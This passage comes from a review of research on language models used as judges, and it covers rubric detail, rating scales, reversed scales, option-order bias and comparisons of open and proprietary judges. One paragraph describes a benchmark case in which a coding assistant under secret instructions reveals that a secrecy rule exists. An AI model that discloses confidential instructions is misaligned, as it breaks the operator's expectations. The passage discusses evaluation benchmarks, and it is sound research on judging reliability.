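| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 | 0.288 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 | 0.289 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 | 0.324 |
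| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 | – |
| Prometheus 2 | – | – | 0.266 | 0.333 |

Giving the judges the criterion's name improved the correlation more than adding its full description did. Averaged over the six general-purpose models, the correlation rose from 0.304 to 0.341 with the name and to 0.358 with the full rubric. The full rubric barely helped GPT-4 Turbo, raised Llama 3 8B's correlation by 0.058, and lowered Phi-3's.

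The gains also came mostly from three of the eight datasets. Full rubrics raised the average correlation by 0.04 to 0.07 on two sets of stories and one of step-by-step reasoning, but changed it by at most 0.014 on the other five. A judge probably needs more guidance to rate "surprise" in a story than "fluency" in a summary.

The small gain for GPT-4 Turbo doesn't show that it ignored the rubric. Most of these rubrics describe qualities such as coherence in ordinary terms, so a judge that already understood the word would give the same scores without the description. Testing whether a judge follows the rubric requires a rubric that asks for something the judge wouldn't do by default. LLMBar did this in 2023 with instructions that asked for unhelpful answers, but Murugadoss and colleagues left testing contradictory instructions to future work.

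A rubric also can't give a judge a skill it lacks. When the criterion was logical correctness, only GPT-4 gave bad solutions low scores, and the other models mostly rated them very good. GPT-4's scores correlated with human scores at 0.68, compared with 0.34 for Llama 3 70B.

Although Prometheus 2 was trained to grade by rubrics, its verdicts with the full rubric were a poorer guide to quality (0.266) than its perplexity (0.333), which measures how predictable the text was to the model. However, the experiment left out the reference answer, which Prometheus 2 had always had in training and which had clearly helped it in its developers' own tests. Reference answers are often missing in practice, but a test without one is not a fair measure of how well Prometheus 2 applies a rubric.

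Newer models show a similar pattern. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten reasoning models, five of them open, with short, medium and long prompts. The medium and long prompts added examples, and the long ones also described each score. The added detail made no real difference to ratings of whether a sentence was positive or negative. It did improve ratings of toxicity, which people also find harder to agree on, raising agreement with human raters from 0.910 to 0.941 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

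Detailed prompts can also change which mistakes a judge makes without changing how many it makes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had the same models check 600 answers to very difficult questions against the correct answers. Accuracy averaged 96.5% and rarely depended on the prompt. But with detailed prompts, the share of errors in which the judge accepted a wrong answer fell by 28.9 percentage points. The accuracy figure is somewhat circular because the researchers took the majority verdict as correct on the 553 items where at least 90% of the judges' verdicts agreed.

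### Scoring out of 5, 10 or 100

In 2024, Lee and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and four small open models grade the same answers on different scales. Scores out of five agreed more closely with scores out of ten than with five verbal grades from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Yes-or-no verdicts agreed poorly with scores out of ten on every criterion.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, posted in January 2026, covers larger models. Li and colleagues had six judges score the same items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Judges could give fractional scores on every scale, such as 3.7 out of 5. The researchers then converted the scores to a 0–1 range and calculated the intraclass correlation, which would be 1 if a judge gave each item the same converted score on all three scales.

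The table shows how consistent each of three open judges' ratings were across the three scales. The STS-B task is to rate how similar two sentences are, and SummEval is a collection of machine-written news summaries.

| Judge | STS-B | SummEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.955 | 0.875 | 0.868 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.922 | 0.678 | 0.680 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.939 | 0.597 | 0.479 |

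All three judges were consistent when they compared sentences, but Mistral-7B's score depended heavily on the rating scale for MT-Bench's open-ended answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 is far larger than Llama-3.3-70B but was less consistent on all three tests, so size doesn't fully explain the differences.

These figures probably exaggerate the effect of the scale. Li and colleagues ran the judges at a temperature of 1, where the software picks each token at random according to its probability, so a judge can give different scores to the same prompt. The researchers didn't run the judges twice on the same scale, so Mistral's 0.479 combines the effect of the scale with this random variation.

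Twelve graduate students scored 150 of the items on all three scales. The six judges' average score agreed best with the students' average on the 0–5 scale, where the intraclass correlation was 0.853, compared with 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10.

This modestly supports using a 0–5 scale. The ranking of the scales differed between tests, with 0–100 best for STS-B and 0–10 best for MT-Bench, and each test contributed only 25 items. Mistral-7B agreed most with the students on 0–100. The students' scores could also vary with the scale, so some of the difference may have come from the students.

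Vaugrante and Hagendorff reached nearly the opposite conclusion about fine scales. Their judges' scores were closer to human ratings on scales of 0 to 1 and 0 to 100 than on scales of 1 to 7 and −3 to 3. After conversion to a seven-point scale, the average error was 0.44 points for the finer scales and 0.55 for the coarser ones.

The two studies can both be right. Li and colleagues allowed fractional scores on every scale, so only the range changed. In the other study, the prompts with examples showed whole numbers on the coarse scales, but the human reference score was an average of 10 or 15 ratings and usually fell between two whole numbers. Even a perfect judge that had to round to a whole number would be off by about a quarter of a point on average. The finer scales may have done better only because they required less rounding.

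On the scale from −3 to 3, judges rated sentences as more toxic than people did, by 0.31 points on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that judges treat zero as "neutral". They would then score a harmless sentence 0 instead of −3, and 0 converts to the middle of the seven-point scale. Longer prompts that explained the scores reduced the error. Changing the scale shifted a judge's average error by as much as 0.93 points.

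### When 1 means excellent

A scale with 1 as the top mark is a stronger test, because it contradicts what judges have usually seen. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, had seven judges grade the same answers on a normal scale and a reversed one. The criteria stayed the same, and only the meaning of the numbers changed. To compare the results, the researchers converted each reversed score back:

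Converted score = lowest score + highest score − reversed score

On a five-point scale this is 6 minus the score, so a reversed 1 becomes a 5. On the ten-point scale used for MT-Bench, it is 11 minus the score.

A judge may also change its mind for no reason, so the researchers ran the normal prompt twice. They then calculated:

Deficit = agreement between two normal runs − agreement between a normal run and the converted reversed run

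Agreement here means the share of answers that got exactly the same score. A small invented example shows how this works.

| Answer | Normal run | Second normal run | Reversed run | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| E | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The two normal runs agree on four answers out of five, or 0.8. The normal and converted scores agree on three, or 0.6, so the deficit is 0.2. Answer C shows the error the test is meant to catch, because the judge kept writing 4 even though a 4 now meant a poor answer. Answer D shows a limit of the test. A 3 means the same in both directions, so a judge that gave every answer a 3 would have a deficit of 0.

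The next table shows the deficits on five tests. BiGGen Bench contains 2,780 responses, each with a rubric written for that task. Deficits in different columns aren't directly comparable, partly because exact agreement is harder to reach with ten possible scores than with five.

| Judge | SummEval | BiGGen Bench | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B, open | 0.169 | 0.123 | 0.333 | 0.140 | 0.222 |
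| gpt-oss-120B, open | 0.077 | 0.044 | 0.124 | 0.022 | 0.082 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, open | 0.049 | 0.064 | 0.150 | 0.011 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, open | 0.027 | 0.053 | 0.120 | 0.044 | 0.045 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.249 | 0.242 | 0.272 | 0.161 | 0.067 |
| gpt-5-mini | 0.042 | 0.008 | 0.067 | 0.017 | 0.117 |
| gpt-5.4 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.155 | 0.000 | 0.017 |

The deficit was above zero in 34 of the 35 cases and above 0.02, the paper's threshold for a meaningful effect, in 30. No judge avoided the deficit on every test. Whether a judge is open or proprietary doesn't explain the pattern, since Qwen3.5-27B had the smallest deficit on SummEval and gpt-4o-mini the largest. Size doesn't explain it either, because Qwen3.5-122B had larger deficits than the 27B version on four of the five tests.

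These judges mostly followed the reversed scale. Even gpt-4o-mini, the worst on SummEval, gave matching scores in 65.2% of cases. If it had ignored the reversal, only its 3s would have matched. However, the old meaning of the numbers still influenced some of the judges' scores.

Correcting for random variation greatly changes the ranking of judges. On SummEval, Gemma-4-31B and gpt-5.4 looked almost equally good before the correction, with agreement of 0.808 and 0.819 between the original and reversed scales. But when nothing changed, Gemma repeated its own score 97.7% of the time and gpt-5.4 only 86.2%, so reversing the scale itself disturbed Gemma about four times as much.

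Describing every score doesn't clearly solve the problem. BiGGen Bench described each score, while the SummEval prompt described only the two ends of the scale. Four judges had a smaller deficit on BiGGen Bench, two had a larger one, and one had the same. The comparison is rough because the tests also contain different tasks.

On SummEval, six of the seven judges were least affected when they graded consistency, or whether the summary's claims match the source article. Kim and colleagues suggest that judges are less affected when they can check a criterion against a text, but they note exceptions, such as the large deficits for safety on BiGGen Bench.

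A score that survives the reversal can still be unreliable. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, studied 17 small open judges on SummEval. They fitted a statistical model that predicts each score from the summary's overall quality, the judge's strictness and the difficulty of the criterion. They then looked for scores far from the prediction and found that the judges' scores were most erratic by this measure on consistency. By their cutoff, 74.7% of summaries were hard for the judges to grade on consistency, compared with 50.8% for people.

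### Does averaging both directions help?

As a remedy, Kim and colleagues propose grading every answer twice, once on the normal scale and once on the reversed one, then converting the reversed score and averaging the two. If an answer gets 4 on the normal scale and 1 on the reversed scale, the 1 converts to 5 and the average is 4.5. This doubles the computation, but nobody has to retrain the model or decide which scale to trust.

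Averaging raised agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases on SummEval and BiGGen Bench, usually by a small amount. On the three tests with pairs of answers, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 cases. The accuracy of gpt-oss-120B on RewardBench, for example, rose from 85.2% to 88.5%.

Most of this gain may come from having two scores instead of one. Averaging any two scores removes some random error and breaks ties by allowing half points. The researchers compared mixed averages with averages of two normal runs and of two reversed runs, for the four open judges on all five tests. The mixed average was not clearly better than both alternatives in any of the 20 cases. For Gemma-4-31B on RewardBench, it beat two normal runs by 2.8 points but two reversed runs by only 0.2.

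The method is still reasonable when a team can't tell which scale direction suits its judge, but it doesn't make the judge follow the scale any better. The two errors cancel only if they are equal in size and opposite in direction, and reversing the scale doesn't guarantee that.

### The order and names of the scores

In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) listed a rubric's scores from 5 to 1 instead of the usual 1 to 5, without changing what each number meant. In other versions, they replaced the numbers with letters from E to A or Roman numerals from i to v. They also tried adding a reference answer that deserved a 5. The table shows the share of scores on BiGGen Bench that differed from those given under the ordinary prompt without a reference answer.

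| Judge | Listed from 5 to 1 | Letters | Roman numerals | Reference added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 18.2% | 16.5% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3, open | 24.2% | 19.9% | 19.5% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, open | 28.6% | 25.1% | 28.9% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, open | 46.2% | 30.5% | 33.0% | 36.5% |
| Mistral-Small-24B, open | 31.0% | 25.4% | 21.8% | 35.4% |

Listing the scores in the opposite order changed nearly half of Qwen3-8B's verdicts. Some of these verdicts would have changed anyway, but the study did not rerun the ordinary prompt to measure how many. Kim and colleagues later found that judges can be inconsistent even at a temperature of 0, where the software always picks the most probable token. On BiGGen Bench, their judges changed between 3% and 19% of scores between identical runs.

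The changes also did surprisingly little harm to accuracy. When the list ran from 5 to 1, correlation with human scores rose slightly, from 0.542 to 0.559 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.615 to 0.623 for GPT-4o. Most changed scores moved by only one point, which may barely affect a correlation but can still decide whether an answer reaches a fixed pass mark.

Li, Dou and colleagues recommend trying unconventional formats, such as letters or a descending list. The evidence for this is weak, because the same format often helped one judge and hurt another. Letters also lowered GPT-4o's correlation with human scores on BiGGen Bench but raised it on FLASK. There is better evidence for their advice to include a reference answer that deserves full marks. A reference with a lower score tended to pull the judge's scores towards that number, while a full-mark reference gave some of the highest accuracy without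 this effect.

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) explains the effect of order by treating a rubric as a multiple-choice question. A judge may favour the option in a particular place, as it may favour the first of two answers. To separate this from a preference for a particular score, the researchers graded each text with ten orderings of the scores, so that every score appeared twice in every place. A judge with no preference for place should choose each place 20% of the time.

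On SummEval, the open model Gemma-3-27B chose the last option 31.4% of the time and the first only 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first option, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B was almost even. The direction of the bias depends on the model, so no single ordering suits every judge. Telling the judges to ignore the order had practically no effect, but giving them two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third.

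The number of possible scores also affected the bias. Xu and colleagues repeated the test with two, three, five and nine options, and five of the six judges were least biased with three or five. Gemma-3-27B's bias roughly doubled between five options and nine. These results give some support to short scales, separate from any evidence about how people use them.

The order of the options can change which answer wins. In tests with four candidate answers per prompt, the researchers compared scores from the usual option order with scores averaged over the ten orderings. The top answer changed for 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the test. Some of these changes probably only broke ties, since candidates often get the same whole-number score and averaging separates them. Averaging over a few random orderings worked about as well as the exact ten-ordering design, and three gave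 roughly two-thirds of the gain in agreement with people.

When a prompt grades several criteria together, their order can also affect the scores. Xu and colleagues found a significant effect of order on 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. In the worst case, a criterion's average score moved by 0.80 points on a five-point scale. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a related problem, in which the verdict on one rubric item depends on which others are in the prompt. Grading each criterion separately avoids both effects but takes more runs.

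### Fine-tuned evaluators on unfamiliar scales

Some fine-tuned evaluators can grade only one criterion at a time. *AgentJudgeBench* had to run Prometheus 2 separately for each of four criteria, while the general-purpose judges in that benchmark could score all four in a single run. Most users have also kept Prometheus 2's five-point scale, so there is little evidence about how it performs on other scales.

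Li and colleagues and Kim and colleagues tested only general-purpose models in their experiments with different and reversed scales, so this gap remains. A direct test would have a fine-tuned evaluator grade the same answers on its training scale and on a new one, and would compare both sets of scores with human ratings. No such test seems to have been published, although several experiments come close.

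- Murugadoss and colleagues tried Prometheus 2 with the two prompts that had no full rubric. They report only that the results were "very poor" and leave them out of their tables. Those prompts still used a scale of 1 to 5, so this shows that the evaluator depended on a full rubric, not that it couldn't use a new scale.
- LlamaIndex got the first Prometheus to answer YES or NO, but also removed the reference answer, so the new labels may not explain its poor verdicts.
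- Wang, Zhang and Choi had Prometheus 2 score pairs of answers from 1 to 9. The better answer got the higher score often enough to show that these scores carried some information about quality. But the experiment measured only which answer scored higher, so an evaluator that never went above 5 could have done just as well.

The last two cases are evidence that a fine-tuned evaluator can produce outputs it didn't see in training. They don't show whether its scores match the prompt's definition of each number.

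Reversing the scale would be a particularly clean test of Prometheus 2, because its usual format and five whole-number scores would stay the same and only the meaning of the scores would change. Every example in its training data treats 5 as the best score, so if the constant-template argument is right, its deficit should be larger than its base model's. If the two deficits were similar, training on a fixed scale would have done less damage than the argument implies.

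### Open and proprietary judges in 2026

The large gap of 2023 has mostly closed for the best open models, but small ones still vary a great deal. The clearest comparison is *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 prompted judges on 2,458 cases with human labels. In each case, the judge was given a long output and one specific requirement, and asked whether the output met it.

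In one case, a coding assistant had secret instructions not to reveal passwords or mention the rule. It refused to reveal a key but explained that a secrecy rule prevented it. The requirement being judged was to keep the instructions secret, but the judge wrongly passed the answer because the refusal itself was correct. A judge has to apply the stated requirement rather than its general impression of the answer.

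The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on met requirements and its accuracy on unmet ones. A judge that marks every requirement as met scores 50%. The research reports average about 7,100 tokens, and the records of coding assistants at work average about 49,400.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
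| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| Kimi K2.6, open | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, open | 90.8% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, open | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, open | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Human annotators | 94.5% | 90.5% |

Kimi K2.6 came second on research reports, within 2.5 points of the best proprietary model, and fourth on coding records, within 5.1 points. Small models have improved a lot. Qwen3.5-9B was 36 points more accurate on reports than Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model of about the same size, but it fell well behind the leaders on the much longer coding records.

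This test measures how well a judge applies a written requirement, which is the part of instruction-following that matters most for grading. A good result doesn't show that the judge can follow other kinds of instructions, such as writing a text of an exact length. Peng and colleagues also found that the weaker judges were more sensitive to the wording of the prompt, so a small open model still needs more careful testing when a user changes the instructions.

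Results from other tasks are similar. *OSReward* (2026) compared judges of AI systems that operate a computer and found the leading open models close behind the best proprietary ones. Smaller open models accounted for most of the average gap between open and proprietary judges. OS-Shepherd-9B, a 9-billion-weight evaluator trained for this task, matched the average of the proprietary judges. Fine-tuning can evidently still make a small model competitive on the task it was trained for, but this result doesn't show how well the model would do on a different one.

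The remaining gap is larger when judging requires difficult knowledge or reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 had overtaken the fine-tuned evaluators on JudgeBench, but Norman and colleagues found that the best open judge in spring 2026 still scored almost ten points below Gemini 3.1 Pro on that benchmark.

A model that agrees with a proprietary judge may not agree with people. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 judges with human raters on texts in eight languages. On subjective criteria, the judges agreed with one another as much as the human raters did, but they agreed with the raters only 58–66% as much as the raters agreed with one another. Most of that gap disappeared on the one criterion with a verifiable answer. Training made the judges use a wider range of scores but didn't bring the pattern of those scores closer to the human pattern.

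The choice of human raters affects the result too. Cong and colleagues tested 17 small open judges, whose rankings of summaries had a correlation of only 0.37 with people's rankings. The correlation rose to 0.69 when the researchers included only the seven judges with at least 7 billion weights and only the expert raters.

The newest proprietary models can be the worst judges on a specialised task. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), judges checked whether a formula correctly expressed a sentence about what a group of agents could achieve. An open Llama model agreed most with people, while the strongest and most recent proprietary models agreed least because they were too strict and rejected faithful paraphrases.
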